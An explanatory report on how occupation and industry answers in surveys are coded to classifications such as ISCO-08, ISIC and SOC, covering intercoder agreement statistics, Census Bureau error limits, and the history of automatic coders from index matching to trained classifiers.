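# How reliable language models are at coding occupation and industry for official statistics

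## Occupation and industry codes and what they are for

Occupation and industry coding turns people's descriptions of their jobs into codes from standard lists. In censuses and labour surveys, statistical agencies ask people what work they do and what their employer makes or sells. The answers are free text, which can't be counted directly because people may describe the same job differently ("bookkeeper" and "I look after the books for a shop") or use one word, such as "engineer", for several different jobs. So a person or a program gives each answer a code, and the agency counts the codes. Large language models now do part of this work.

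Occupation is the kind of work a person does, and industry is the kind of business the employer runs. A nurse in a car factory, for example, has a health occupation but works in the manufacturing industry. The U.S. Census Bureau's large yearly household survey, the American Community Survey (ACS), therefore has questions about the employer's name and kind of business, and separate questions about the person's main occupation and most important duties. *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models* (Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Bureau employee, who might write "Federal statistical agency" for the industry and "Data scientist" for the occupation.

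Most answers are less tidy. Rossow, Edison and colleagues (2025) reproduce a maize farmer's record in *Transforming Zambia's Labour Force Survey using artificial intelligence*. The interviewer wrote "Subsistence Crop Farmer" under job title, "Subsistence Crop Farmer Growing of Maize" under tasks and duties, and "Subsistence Crop Farmer Growing Crops for Sale" under the main activity of the workplace. A later coder has only these three entries to work from. The record has the codes 6310 for occupation and 0111 for industry.

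### How a classification is built

A classification is an official list of categories with a code for each. Zambia uses two international classifications, ISCO-08 (the 2008 edition of the International Standard Classification of Occupations) and ISIC Rev. 4 (the fourth revision of the International Standard Industrial Classification of All Economic Activities). In both, the first digit or digits of a code identify a broad group, and each further digit narrows it. ISIC also groups its two-digit codes into broader sections, each labelled with a letter.

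| Level | Occupation (ISCO-08) | Industry (ISIC Rev. 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Broadest | 6: Skilled agricultural, forestry and fishery workers | A: Agriculture, forestry and fishing |
| Two digits | 63: Subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers | 01: Crop and animal production, hunting and related services |
| Three digits | 631: Subsistence crop farmers | 011: Growing of non-perennial crops |
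| Four digits | 6310: Subsistence crop farmers | 0111: Growing of cereals (except rice), leguminous crops and oil seeds |

The digit level, or how much detail is kept, matters for judging errors. A coder who gives the maize farm 0112, the class for rice, is wrong at four digits but right at three, and a table of employment in crop growing is unaffected. A coder who gives the farmer 6111, the ISCO code for people who grow field crops and vegetables for the market, is already wrong at the second digit. The numbers are labels, so the arithmetic distance between two codes means nothing. Some digits also add no information. ISCO group 631 has only one category beneath it, so the final zero in 6310 only fills the fourth place.

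Each code has a definition. The definition of 6310, reproduced in *Subsistence Crop Farmers* on World Of Taxonomy, a website that republishes classifications, covers people who grow crops to provide their own household with food, shelter and sometimes a little cash. The entry also lists typical tasks, such as preparing the soil and sowing, and sample job titles, such as subsistence gardener. Its notes exclude crop farm labourers, who belong in 9211, and people who mainly fetch water or gather firewood for the household, who belong in 9624.

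The maize farmer raises a different boundary problem, because the third line of the record includes the words "for sale". Under the official note in World Of Taxonomy's *61 Market-oriented Skilled Agricultural Workers*, the choice of group depends on the main aim of production. A farmer who grows food mainly for the household stays in group 63, even if a large surplus means that more is sold than eaten. Only a farmer who produces mainly for the market goes in group 61. The record doesn't include the farmer's main aim, but the word "subsistence" appears in all three lines, which makes 6310 the better choice. This repetition is weaker evidence than it looks, because interviewers often enter nearly the same words in all three fields, as Rossow and colleagues also report. The industry code is more certain, because maize is a cereal whether it is sold or eaten at home.

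The American list of occupations, the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), has the same parts in a stricter order. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*, the first sentence of a definition lists duties that every worker in the occupation must perform. A "may" sentence lists optional duties, and "includes" and "excludes" sentences settle borderline cases. A separate file lists job titles that match exactly one occupation. Coders also use indexes, which are long alphabetical lists that link everyday wording to codes. The Census Bureau's indexes contain over 23,000 industry titles and 33,000 occupation titles, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about Industry and Occupation*.

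Every job needs a code, but no classification can list every job, so the remaining jobs go into categories labelled "not elsewhere classified" (n.e.c.). For example, ISCO 1219 covers managers in business services and administration who fit none of the neighbouring codes. In the SOC, these categories have "All Other" in the title and a code that ends in 9. In ISIC, a farm that grows cut flowers falls into 0119, the class for other non-perennial crops. The definition of an n.e.c. category has hardly any content, and a coder can choose the category properly only after ruling out its neighbours. This makes it awkward for any method that compares the words of an answer with the words of a definition.

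### The main lists and their keepers

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, maintains ISCO and is named as its custodian in the resolution by which experts adopted the 2008 edition. The United Nations Statistics Division maintains ISIC, and according to its *ISIC* page, most countries have used or adapted the classification since 1948. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office, makes the final decisions on the SOC, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics chairs the committee that prepares them.

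| Classification | Covers | Categories at each level, broad to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| ISCO-08 | Occupations, international | 10, 43, 130, 436 |
| SOC 2018 | Occupations, United States | 23, 98, 459, 867 |
| ISIC Rev. 4 | Industries, international | 21, 88, 238, 419 |
| ISIC Rev. 5 | Industries, international | 22, 87, 258, 463 |

Two regional industry lists matter as much in practice. NACE is the European Union's counterpart to ISIC, and its codes also have up to four digits. The United States, Canada and Mexico jointly developed the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), which in 1997 replaced an older American list, the Standard Industrial Classification (SIC). NAICS codes run from two digits for a sector to six for a national industry. The United Kingdom has its own SIC and SOC, which share only their names with the American ones.

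The code for a maize farm depends on the classification. NACE puts it under 01.11, the European equivalent of ISIC 0111. NAICS has a separate code for corn farming, 111150. The SOC classifies a person who runs a commercial maize farm as a manager, under 11-9013, but excludes a family that grows maize only to eat, because the SOC covers only work for pay or profit.

Agencies also revise the lists every decade or so, so a code has a definite meaning only together with its edition. Division 45 of ISIC Rev. 4, the sale and repair of motor vehicles, no longer exists in Rev. 5, which moved its contents elsewhere, according to the United Nations Statistics Division's *Introduction to ISIC, Rev. 5* (2025). Rev. 5 also added 18 classes for intermediaries, such as firms that arrange accommodation for others. The next SOC is scheduled to take effect in 2028, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics'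 *2028 SOC Revision*. Each revision leaves agencies with old records to recode, a problem that Insee, the French statistical institute, has faced with its business register.

### Who assigns the codes

In clerical coding, trained staff read the answers and assign codes. The ACS produces over 2 million industry and occupation answers to code each year. Until survey year 2012, clerical coders at the Census Bureau's processing centre in Jeffersonville, Indiana, reviewed every case. From then on, an autocoder (any software that assigns codes without a person) coded some cases, and about 70 percent still went to the clerical coders. A coder there compares the written answer with the entries in the indexes, checks the employer against a list of company names, and considers other information about the respondent, such as place of residence, age and education. The Bureau's stated aim is to assign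 the "best codes", but an answer may not contain enough information to find the true code.

In Zambia, interviewers assign the codes during face-to-face interviews, under time pressure. The two codebooks are 433 and 306 pages long. Rossow and colleagues watched the fieldwork for a week in two areas and found that interviewers search an electronic codebook by keyword, so a bad spelling mistake can keep them from finding the right code. Interviewers also often write down only a few words when the respondent has given a long account, and any person or program that codes the record later has only those few words to work from. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes a similar limit in American household surveys, where coders usually cannot ask the respondent a follow-up question. In business surveys they can often call the employer, so those surveys support finer occupational detail.

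### Tables, registers and personal files

Employment by sector is the most familiar figure that depends on the codes. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects total U.S. employment to grow from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, with private health care and social assistance adding over 2.2 million jobs and retail trade losing 27,500, or 0.2 percent. These figures require an industry code for every job, and a change as small as retail's leaves little room for coding errors. Zambia bases its industrial, fiscal and monetary policy on its quarterly labour survey. U.S. agencies also tabulate occupation by age, sex, race and earnings, and employers use a special tabulation of this kind to draw up affirmative action plans.

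Occupational mobility, the share of workers who move from one occupation to another between two dates, is more sensitive to coding because it needs two codes per person. If one coder gives the maize farmer 6310 this year and another gives 6111 next year, the statistics show a move from subsistence to commercial farming even though the farmer's work has not changed.

In all these cases the agency uses the codes to produce totals, and once it has added up the records nobody needs to know which code a particular respondent had. Some errors also cancel, because a rice farmer coded as a maize farmer may offset a maize farmer coded as a rice farmer. Even when the Census Bureau releases individual records to researchers, it first merges any code that covers fewer than 10,000 people nationally, after weighting, with a similar one.

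A business register works differently. It is an agency's list of firms, with an industry code against each name, and the code stays there until somebody corrects it. Each unit gets exactly one, for the activity that adds the most value. The rule for finding that activity has a surprising result. The United Nations Statistics Division gives the example of a firm that makes and sells machinery:

| Activity | ISIC class | Share of value added |
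|---|---|---|
| Wholesale of other machinery | 4659 | 28% |
| Making metal-forming machinery and machine tools | 2822 | 21% |
| Six other activities in manufacturing, design and trade, together with one more kind of machinery | various | 51% |

The firm's largest single activity is wholesale, but it is coded to manufacturing because the coder must work from the top down. Manufacturing as a whole makes up 52 percent of the firm's value added, against 35 percent for trade. Within manufacturing, division 28 (machinery) has the largest share, at 40 percent. Within that division, group 282 has the largest share, at 32 percent, and the largest class in that group is 2822, which becomes the firm's code. A coder who went straight to the largest class would wrongly code the firm to wholesale. Coders can also be misled by names. A shipyard that only dismantles ships belongs in waste recovery (3830),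 but a coder who went by the word "shipyard" would put it in shipbuilding.

A wrong code in a register affects an identifiable firm, since governments increasingly use ISIC codes for tax collection and business licences. Occupation codes can also be attached to named people. An EU legal act on EUR-Lex requires visa officials to record each applicant's occupation from a fixed list that draws on ISCO. The classifications were not designed for these uses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes the SOC as designed solely for statistical purposes and leaves others to judge, case by case, whether it suits anything else. An error rate that is tolerable in an employment table may therefore be too high for a register or a visa file, even with the same software and classification.

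### Language models and trained classifiers

Until recently, autocoders that learned from data were mostly classifiers, programs trained for a single task. Developers train a classifier on a large stock of answers that clerical coders have already coded, until it reproduces their choices. Given the maize farmer's three lines, a classifier for ISCO-08 computes a probability for each of the 436 codes and returns the most probable one. It can return the wrong code, but not one outside its list. It also needs many coded examples for each category, and must be retrained on new examples when a new edition of the classification comes out. Rossow and colleagues had about 1,000 Zambian records coded by experts, an average of little more than two for each ISCO code.

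A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that a developer has trained on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. The user can describe the task in ordinary language, paste in the definitions from the codebook and ask for a code, with or without a few worked examples. The model doesn't need to be trained on coded survey answers first, and moving to a new edition of the codebook can be as simple as pasting in different definitions.

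The two kinds of program can also be combined. A developer can replace the part of a language model that produces text with a fixed list of codes, as the Census Bureau did for the autocoder it introduced in late 2025. Without such a restriction, the model gives the maize farmer's record the code 6310 because those digits are a likely continuation of the text. Nothing in how it works prevents it from producing 6315, which looks like an ISCO code but doesn't correspond to any occupation.

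## How often trained people agree on a code

Tests measure a language model's errors against reference codes, usually assigned by an expert who has read the same answers. But in several studies, two trained people who independently gave four-digit occupation codes to the same job descriptions chose different codes for about half of them. A model's error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often trained people disagree.

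### Percent agreement, kappa and PABAK

The simplest measure of intercoder agreement is the share of records to which two people, working independently, give the same code. For example, if two clerks each code the same 100 farm records as either 6310 (subsistence crop farmers) or 6111 (people who grow crops for the market), their agreement is the percentage of records they code the same way.

| | Clerk B: 6310 | Clerk B: 6111 | Total |
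|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk A: 6310 | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Clerk A: 6111 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The clerks match on 84 + 4 = 88 records, so percent agreement is 88 percent.

Some of those matches are luck. Both clerks use 6310 for 90 percent of the records. If they handed out codes in these proportions without reading a single answer, they would both pick 6310 for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the records and both pick 6111 for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent, which makes 82 percent by chance. (With more codes, one multiplies the two clerks' shares for each code and adds up the products.) Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the clerks covered:

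kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the two clerks, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. Kappa is 1 when the clerks always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

A kappa of 0.33 seems harsh on two people who match almost nine times in ten. It comes out so low because nearly all the farms in the sample are of one kind. PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, removes this effect. It ignores how often the clerks used each code and assumes that all the codes are equally likely. With K codes, chance agreement is then simply 1/K, and the formula becomes:

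PABAK = (K × observed agreement − 1) ÷ (K − 1)

With two codes, that gives (2 × 0.88 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1) = 0.76.

For an agency that wants to count commercial farmers, kappa is the better warning of disagreement. At least one clerk chose 6111 for 16 of the records, and the clerks agreed on only 4 of those 16, which does not show in PABAK. PABAK is more useful for comparing surveys, because kappa can differ between a farming province and a city even when the clerks are equally good in both.

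With hundreds of codes, kappa is usually close to percent agreement, because chance agreement can't exceed the share of the most common code, which is usually small. If no code covers more than 5 percent of the records and the clerks agree on half of them, percent agreement is 0.50 and kappa is at least 0.47. Kappa can fall well below percent agreement, even at four digits, if one code covers a large part of the workforce, as 6310 (subsistence crop farmers) might in a country of smallholders.

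### Double-coding studies

*Intercoder-reliability for coding occupations according to ISCO-88* (Maaz, Trautwein and colleagues, 2009) used a random sample of 300 school-leavers from a German study of 4,730. The school-leavers had described their parents' jobs in two open answers, one for the occupation and one for what the parent actually did. Two commercial institutes with long experience of such work coded the answers to ISCO-88, the edition before ISCO-08, and neither knew that the other was coding them. The table gives their agreement on the fathers' jobs. The paper doesn't report PABAK, so that column is calculated from its percentages with the formula above.

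| Digit level | Number of codes | Percent agreement | Kappa | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 74.7% | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Two | 28 | 66.0% | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Three | 116 | 55.6% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Four | 390 | 47.8% | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The three measures are nearly the same at four digits but differ at one digit. The one-digit kappa implies a chance agreement of about 21 percent, about twice the 10 percent that PABAK assumes, because the fathers' jobs cluster in a few of the ten groups.

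For the mothers' jobs, the institutes agreed on 52.2 percent of the four-digit codes. With about 300 records, the margin of error on such a figure is about 6 points either way. Maaz and colleagues point out that many of the mismatches are trivial. For example, a vague answer may not settle whether somebody is a cashier in a bank (4211) or a clerk at its counter (4212). Such cases can't explain all the disagreement, though, because the institutes gave different four-digit codes to 52 percent of the fathers' jobs, and almost half of those differed at the first digit.

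The mismatches did little harm to the researchers' own purpose of measuring social background. The researchers converted each code into a score for socio-economic status, and the scores from the two institutes correlated at 0.85 for fathers and 0.86 for mothers.

Two students who had never coded occupations before also coded the same answers. They received training, worked from a coding handbook without a time limit, and could look up the parent's education, employment status and type of employer. They chose the same code for 49.8 percent of the fathers and 47.1 percent of the mothers, about as often as the professionals did. The extra information did not raise agreement. For the fathers, the students disagreed most when both had looked up a lot of it, probably because they did so only when the answer was unclear. They agreed more often on records they felt sure about, but their confidence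 ratings had a correlation of only 0.25, so a record that one found easy was often hard for the other.

*How Standardized is Occupational Coding?* (Massing, Wasmer and colleagues, 2019) found similar results when it compared several agencies' coding of the same answers from two surveys, the German General Social Survey and the German field test of an international study of adult skills. At four digits, kappa between agencies was about 0.5, and some of the differences were systematic. Each agency judged 1.8 to 4.9 percent of answers impossible to code, but they disagreed about which ones. Longer answers led to less agreement, possibly because they mention several tasks that can each fit a different code, so asking respondents to write more may not help.

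These results are near the bottom of the published range. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of 44 to 89 percent for manual occupation coding, from a 2003 review of studies in epidemiology, where researchers use job codes to estimate who was exposed to which hazards. The paper reports 51 to 56 percent for its own test data, from a study called AsiaLymph. The range is wide partly because the studies coded different jobs with different classifications, and partly because training helps. In one trial in the review, clear instructions on how to decide raised agreement from 69 to 89 percent for occupation and from 92 to 98 percent for industry. In another, coders who got regular feedback on their errors went from 82 to 92 percent on occupation. Even so, agreement above 75 percent was hard to reach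 with three-digit codes, and few studies got above 90 percent even with one-digit codes.

Industry codes tend to be easier, as the trial with clear instructions suggests, but experts still disagree on them. When the European Union replaced NACE 2.0 with NACE 2.1, Insee had about 25 experts assign new codes to about 30,000 descriptions of businesses. Most were hard cases, in which one old code corresponds to several new ones. As a check, three experts independently coded the same descriptions. All three chose the same code for 62 percent of them, only two agreed on 34 percent, and all three differed on 4 percent. On average, any two of these experts therefore agreed on 0.62 + 0.34 ÷ 3, or about 73 percent, of the descriptions.

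That looks much better than the German results, but the task was narrower. Under Insee's protocol, the expert reads the description, checks the old code, and reviews the candidates for the new one and their explanatory notes before deciding. There are usually two to five candidates, not 732. A PABAK based on 73 percent agreement is only 0.47 with two candidates and 0.67 with five. The French experts may well be better than the German institutes, but these figures aren't enough to show that.

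### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement of 50 percent does not mean that each coder is wrong half the time. Let p be the probability that a coder picks the right code. Two coders who work independently are both right with probability p × p. They can also match by making the same mistake, but with hundreds of wrong codes to choose from, suppose that this is rare. Then:

agreement ≈ p², so p ≈ √agreement

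When two coders agree on 50 percent of records, p is about 0.71, so each coder is wrong on about 29 percent. They disagree more often than either one is wrong because a mistake by either coder prevents a match.

Insee's panel allows a rough check of this reasoning. If each expert is right with probability p, all three are right with probability p³. If p³ is 0.62, p is 0.85. The formula then predicts that a pair will agree on 73 percent of records, which is what Insee's figures imply, and that at least two of the three experts will be right on 94 percent. In fact, at least two agreed on 96 percent. The extra 2 points are about what one would expect if two experts sometimes chose the same wrong code, which is easy to do with so few candidates.

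The main weakness of the calculation is that it ignores shared mistakes. A British social survey once recorded a sudden rise in the number of able seamen, which turned out to come from McDonald's staff with the job title "crew member". Two coders who relied on that title would have agreed on the wrong code. If coders who are both wrong choose the same wrong code half the time, 50 percent agreement implies a p of 0.67, not 0.71. If they always choose the same wrong code, p is only 0.5.

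People who learned to code together are especially likely to share mistakes, and this may have happened in the study by Maaz and colleagues. The two students, who had the same trainer and handbook, agreed with each other on 49.8 percent of the fathers' jobs and with the institutes on only 42 to 48 percent. If they had simply been worse coders than the professionals, they should have agreed with each other least. However, the gap is small for 300 records, and it doesn't appear for the mothers' jobs.

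Some answers are also harder to code than others. If 40 percent are so clear that every coder gets them right, and coders get the rest right 41 percent of the time, two coders will agree on about 50 percent of all records, but each will be right on only 65 percent. The square root therefore overestimates accuracy, as it does when coders share mistakes.

Different house rules have the opposite effect. Two agencies that always code a certain kind of answer differently will never agree on it, even if one of them is right every time. Massing and colleagues found systematic differences of this kind between German agencies. So 0.71 is only a rough estimate, which is probably too high for two clerks from the same office and may be too low for two agencies with different rules.

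A deeper problem is that p is defined as if every answer had a right code. According to Langezaal and colleagues, job descriptions have no single objective code, apart from the examples printed in the coding index. For the maize farmer who grows "for sale", one careful coder could defend 6310 and another 6111, and expertise cannot settle which is right without another question to the farmer. The same coder may even code the same answer differently on another day.

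### Scoring against one person's codes

This affects any test whose reference codes come from one person, because a perfect coder would match that person only when the person is right. The table shows the effect, assuming the formula above holds.

| Two people agree on | Each is right on about | A perfect coder would seem to err on |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 66% | 34% |
| 50% | 71% | 29% |
| 73% | 85% | 15% |
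| 89% | 94% | 6% |

Where two trained people agree on 50 percent of the records, a program exactly as good as they are would also match one of them on 50 percent. Someone who saw only that score would conclude that the program was wrong half the time.

Dividing the program's match rate by human accuracy gives a fairer estimate of the program's accuracy. If two people agree on 50 percent of a sample, each person's accuracy is about 0.71, the square root of 0.50. A program that matches one of them on 45 percent then has an accuracy of about 0.45 ÷ 0.71, or 64 percent. This method requires a second person to code the same records, because an agreement rate from another survey may not apply. It also assumes that the program doesn't share the person's mistakes, and a classifier trained on that person's past work very likely does. If the person habitually gives bank cashiers the code for counter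 clerks, a classifier that learns this habit is marked correct on those records and can outscore a perfect coder, who is marked wrong.

The Census Bureau has checked how often its own reference codes were wrong. Thompson, Kornbau and Vesely (2014), in *Creating an Automated Industry and Occupation Coding Process*, took 2,000 records on which the Bureau's autocoder and a clerk had disagreed, half on industry and half on occupation. The most experienced clerks available recoded them, with as much time for research as they needed. Where the autocoder's confidence scores were highest, these experts agreed with it more often than with the original clerk. At lower scores, the original clerks did better. A test against the clerks' codes had counted all 2,000 disagreements as autocoder errors.

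Using more than one coder per record improves the reference codes, but how much depends on how accurate the coders are. If three coders are each right 71 percent of the time and rarely make the same mistake, at least two of them will be right on about 80 percent of records. If each is right 85 percent of the time, that rises to 94 percent. When all three disagree, someone still has to choose a code, and some of these records may have no right answer. When Insee scored language models against its experts' codes, it attributed a substantial share of the mismatches to ambiguous descriptions or mistakes in the old codes, so it treats its own accuracy figures with caution.

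### The Census Bureau's 6 percent limit

A 29 percent error rate for trained people seems to contradict the Census Bureau's rules. Beckhusen and colleagues state that the Bureau requires its clerical coders to have an error rate of 6 percent or less, and that it chose the threshold for its new autocoder to give about the same rate. They don't explain how the Bureau measures the clerks' errors. The Bureau's *Data Preparation and Processing for Housing Units and Group Quarters*, a chapter of the ACS manual from the late 2000s, describes the check used then, when the limit was 5 percent.

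Under that procedure, a clerk who couldn't assign a code passed the case to a specialist called a referralist, who had 16 more hours of training and could search the internet and state business registries. About 18 percent of industry and occupation answers went this way. The Bureau then drew a fixed share of the finished cases, 10 percent according to the manual's diagram, and another coder independently coded each one. Where the two codes differed, staff decided which was correct. Each clerk had to reach 95 percent agreement every month and meet a minimum speed to stay qualified. The U.S. Census Bureau's general standard for coding, *Statistical Quality Standard C3*, also requires it to monitor the quality of coding operations and correct problems, and lists error rates and referral rates as examples of what to monitor.

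The figure of 5 or 6 percent is therefore best understood as the share of a clerk's codes that the Bureau judged wrong after reconciliation. Before reconciliation, two clerks differ on a larger share of records. Even if each clerk were wrong on only 6 percent of records, two of them working independently would differ on up to 12 percent, since 1 − 0.94² is 0.116. A reconciler can also let the clerk's code stand when both codes are defensible, and a mismatch that would count as a disagreement in a German double-coding study is then not counted as an error.

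The clerks also have advantages that the German coders lacked. They can refer the hardest answers to somebody else. They work in one office, with the same training, index and list of employers, so they are likely to resolve vague answers in the same way. An agency that publishes a time series may value this consistency more than strict accuracy. But the check compares clerks with colleagues who follow the same rules, so if a rule is wrong, their codes will match and the check will miss the error.

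The two kinds of figure are easily compared with each other. When Thompson and colleagues built the earlier autocoder, they took the clerks' 5 percent limit as their target and measured the program by how often it disagreed with the clerks' codes. The clerks' figure came from reconciled codes, while the program's came from raw mismatches with a single clerk. The comparison was unfair to the program, because the clerks' mistakes counted against it along with its own. It was also too lenient in one respect, because 5 percent was the worst rate the Bureau allowed and many clerks may have done better. The team saw this second problem, so they had the 2,000 records recoded before deciding how many cases to leave to the program.

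A fair comparison needs the raw rate at which clerks disagree with each other on the same records. If the Bureau still checks its clerks as the manual describes, it already has the data to calculate one, because the second coder assigns a code before anyone reconciles the two codes.

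## Automatic coding before large language models

In older systems, an autocoder gives each code a confidence score, meant to show how likely the code is to be right. Records that score below a threshold the agency chooses go to a human coder. The coding rate is the share of records that the autocoder codes itself. The eight invented records below, with ISCO-08 codes, show how the threshold affects the coding rate.

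| Answer | Autocoder's code | Reference code | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school teacher | 2341 | 2341 | 0.97 |
| Taxi driver | 8322 | 8322 | 0.95 |
| Grows maize to feed the family | 6310 | 6310 | 0.88 |
| Crew member, burger restaurant | 8350 (ships' deck crews) | 9411 (fast food preparers) | 0.81 |
| Cashier in a bank | 4211 | 4211 | 0.74 |
| Nurse in a hospital | 2221 | 2221 | 0.63 |
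| Looks after the books for a shop | 5221 (shopkeepers) | 3313 (accounting associate professionals) | 0.52 |
| Engineer, repairs factory machines | 2144 (mechanical engineers) | 7233 (machinery mechanics) | 0.29 |

Without a threshold, the coding rate is 100 percent and three of the eight codes are wrong. With a threshold of 0.60, the autocoder codes six records (75 percent) and gets one wrong. At 0.85 it codes only three (38 percent), all correctly. But the clerks then also have to code the cashier and the nurse, which the autocoder got right at 0.60. An error rate therefore means little without the coding rate, and two systems can be compared fairly only if both code the same share of the same records.

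### Matching answers to an index

For the 1990 Census, the Census Bureau had to code the jobs of about 22 million people, which would have cost around $15 million by hand. It used an expert system, a program that applies rules and word lists drawn up by specialists. Gillman and Appel, in *Automated Coding Research at the Census Bureau*, describe how it coded an answer:

1. The program puts each word into a standard form and looks up its weight. A word that appears in few index phrases and points to few codes has a high weight, so "electrician" would count for more than "worker".
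2. If the answer contains certain key words, special rules assign the code directly.
3. Otherwise the program takes the word with the highest weight, retrieves every index phrase that contains it, and scores each phrase against the answer.
4. If any phrase scores above a minimum, the record gets the code of the best one. If none does, the program tries the next word.

The Bureau also set a separate threshold for each code. It sorted the expert-coded records for each code by score and went down the list as long as the share of correct codes stayed above a target. In the 1990 Census, the system coded 57 percent of industry answers with an error rate of 6.2 percent, and 37 percent of occupation answers with an error rate of 11.8 percent. More than 500 clerks in Kansas City coded the rest.

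The thresholds rejected some correct codes, as in the invented example. Among the kinds of match that produced most of the occupation codes, about two thirds of the codes below the threshold were correct. The index also poorly reflected how people write. When the Bureau ran about 200,000 test records through the system, 57 percent of the index's 30,359 occupation phrases never appeared among the top three candidates for any record.

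CASCOT, a program from the University of Warwick in Britain, also compares the words of a job title with the words of a classification. According to the university, its rules include lists of abbreviations, replacement words, equivalent word endings and words that should count for less. Each code gets a score from 1 to 100, and a title too vague to determine the code, such as "Teacher" or "Engineer", always scores below 40. The university's *Cascot* page reports that 80 percent of records in its test scored above 40, and that 80 percent of those matched good manual coding. Its *FAQ* puts the best threshold at around 64 and says the program can process about 100,000 job titles an hour, against about 100 for an experienced person.

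### Learning from past clerical coding

Another approach is to learn from answers that clerks have already coded instead of using an index. Creecy and Masand (1992), in *Trading MIPS and Memory*, compared each new census answer with a file of 132,247 coded returns and chose a code from the most similar ones. This picked up patterns that a specialist would be unlikely to write into a rule. For example, 98 percent of the uses of "attorneys" belonged to the legal services industry, but only 68 percent of the uses of "attorney". Combinations of words helped even more. The code was general machinery 24 percent of the time when the industry answer contained "shop", 29 percent when the occupation answer contained "machinist", and 93 percent when both words appeared.

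The system took four person-months to build, compared with 192 for the expert system. It would have removed 60 percent of the clerical work, compared with 47 percent for the expert system, with error rates about the same as the clerks'. The person-month figures exclude the work of coding the 132,247 returns, which both projects needed. Gillman and Appel note that the training and test records came from the same file, which makes the results of a system that learns look better, and that the computer cost over $1 million.

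From 2012 until late 2025, the Census Bureau used an autocoder for the American Community Survey that combined word lists with machine learning. Thompson and colleagues built the lists from 1.5 million answers that clerks had coded for the 2010 survey. They split each answer into single words, pairs of words and the complete entry, and counted the codes that went with each. "Waiter in restaurant", for instance, occurred 45 times, and clerks had coded it as waiter 35 times (78 percent). A word or pair went on the list if it occurred at least 30 times and had the same code at least half the time. A complete entry needed only 15 occurrences. A new answer usually matched several items on the lists, so it had several candidate codes.

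To choose between the candidates, the team used logistic regression, a formula that turns several facts into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Here p is the estimated probability that a clerk would choose the candidate. Each x is a fact about the candidate or the record, such as the 78 percent above, the respondent's age group or the number of words in the answer. The software sets the weights b so that p is high for the codes that clerks actually chose in past records. The candidate with the highest p becomes the code, and p serves as its confidence score. Specialists then wrote direct rules for common mistakes. On over 800,000 records kept back for testing, the finished system differed from the clerk's code at these rates:

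| Coding rate | Industry: differs from clerk | Occupation: differs from clerk |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.01% | 4.49% |
| 40% | 2.12% | 5.30% |
| 50% | 3.96% | 8.35% |
| 60% | 5.39% | 13.43% |

These disagreement rates are averages over all the records coded so far, so they understate the disagreement among the records added last. When the coding rate for occupation rises from 50 to 60 percent, the disagreement rate rises from 8.35 to 13.43 percent, which means that about 39 percent of the added records have a different code from the clerk's.

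To set the threshold, the team went down the 2,000 disagreements that expert clerks had recoded, starting from the highest score, until the experts began to side with the original clerk more often than with the autocoder. For occupation this happened at a coding rate of about 40 percent, but the loss was small up to 43 percent, so they chose that rate, with 5.86 percent disagreement. For industry they chose 56 percent, with 4.53 percent disagreement. The autocoder for the 2000 Census had coded 55 percent of both, but differed from the clerks on about 10 percent of industry codes and 13 percent of occupation codes. Thompson and colleagues could have had similar coverage but decided the extra volume wasn't worth the errors.

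### Injury reports at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has the strongest evidence that a trained classifier can outperform the people who supplied its training data. Its survey of workplace injuries collects about 300,000 reports a year. Each report has a job title and a short account of the accident, and needs an occupation code and five codes for the injury. Software assigned 26 percent of the occupation codes in 2014 and about 75 percent by 2016. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Alexander Measure, 2017) describes the system, which used a form of logistic regression that computes a probability for every code in the classification at once. Its inputs include words, pairs of words, the employer's name and industry, and four-letter fragments of words, which help with misspellings.

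For the test, three experts in different regions recoded each of 1,000 reports from 2011 without seeing the original code or talking to each other. National experts then settled the disagreements. Measured against these reference codes, the original clerical process, including its later checks, had the right occupation code for 68.3 percent of the reports. The regression was right for 75.0 percent and a new neural network for 78.6 percent, with every record coded. The network was also ahead on all five injury codes.

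This test is fairer than most because the reference codes didn't come from the clerks whose work was being tested. A classifier can be more accurate than the clerks whose codes it was trained on if their mistakes differ, because over more than a million records, the code they most often give to a certain wording is usually right, even if many of them get it wrong. But careful experts may still be more accurate than the network. The regional experts agreed with each other on 70.4 percent of the codes on average. If that figure holds for occupation, which the paper doesn't specify, the square-root estimate puts each expert's accuracy at about 84 percent.

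Some of the remaining errors come from ambiguous job titles, not from the software. One worker's title was "firefighter/paramedic", and the SOC has separate codes for firefighters and paramedics. Rare occupations are also hard to code. The clerks reached 46.4 and the network 56.0 on a score from 0 to 100 that gives every occupation equal weight, regardless of its size.

### Why ordinary text classifiers struggle

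Assigning industry codes is harder than sorting emails or film reviews, which off-the-shelf classifiers already do very well. Statistics Spain built CodIA, a tool that assigns industry codes under the Spanish version of NACE. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why the task is hard. The classification has 664 classes, and the boundaries between them are subtle and sometimes blurred. Some classes cover one activity and others a great variety. Many of the descriptions to be coded are incomplete or ambiguous, and they range from a single word to a long paragraph.

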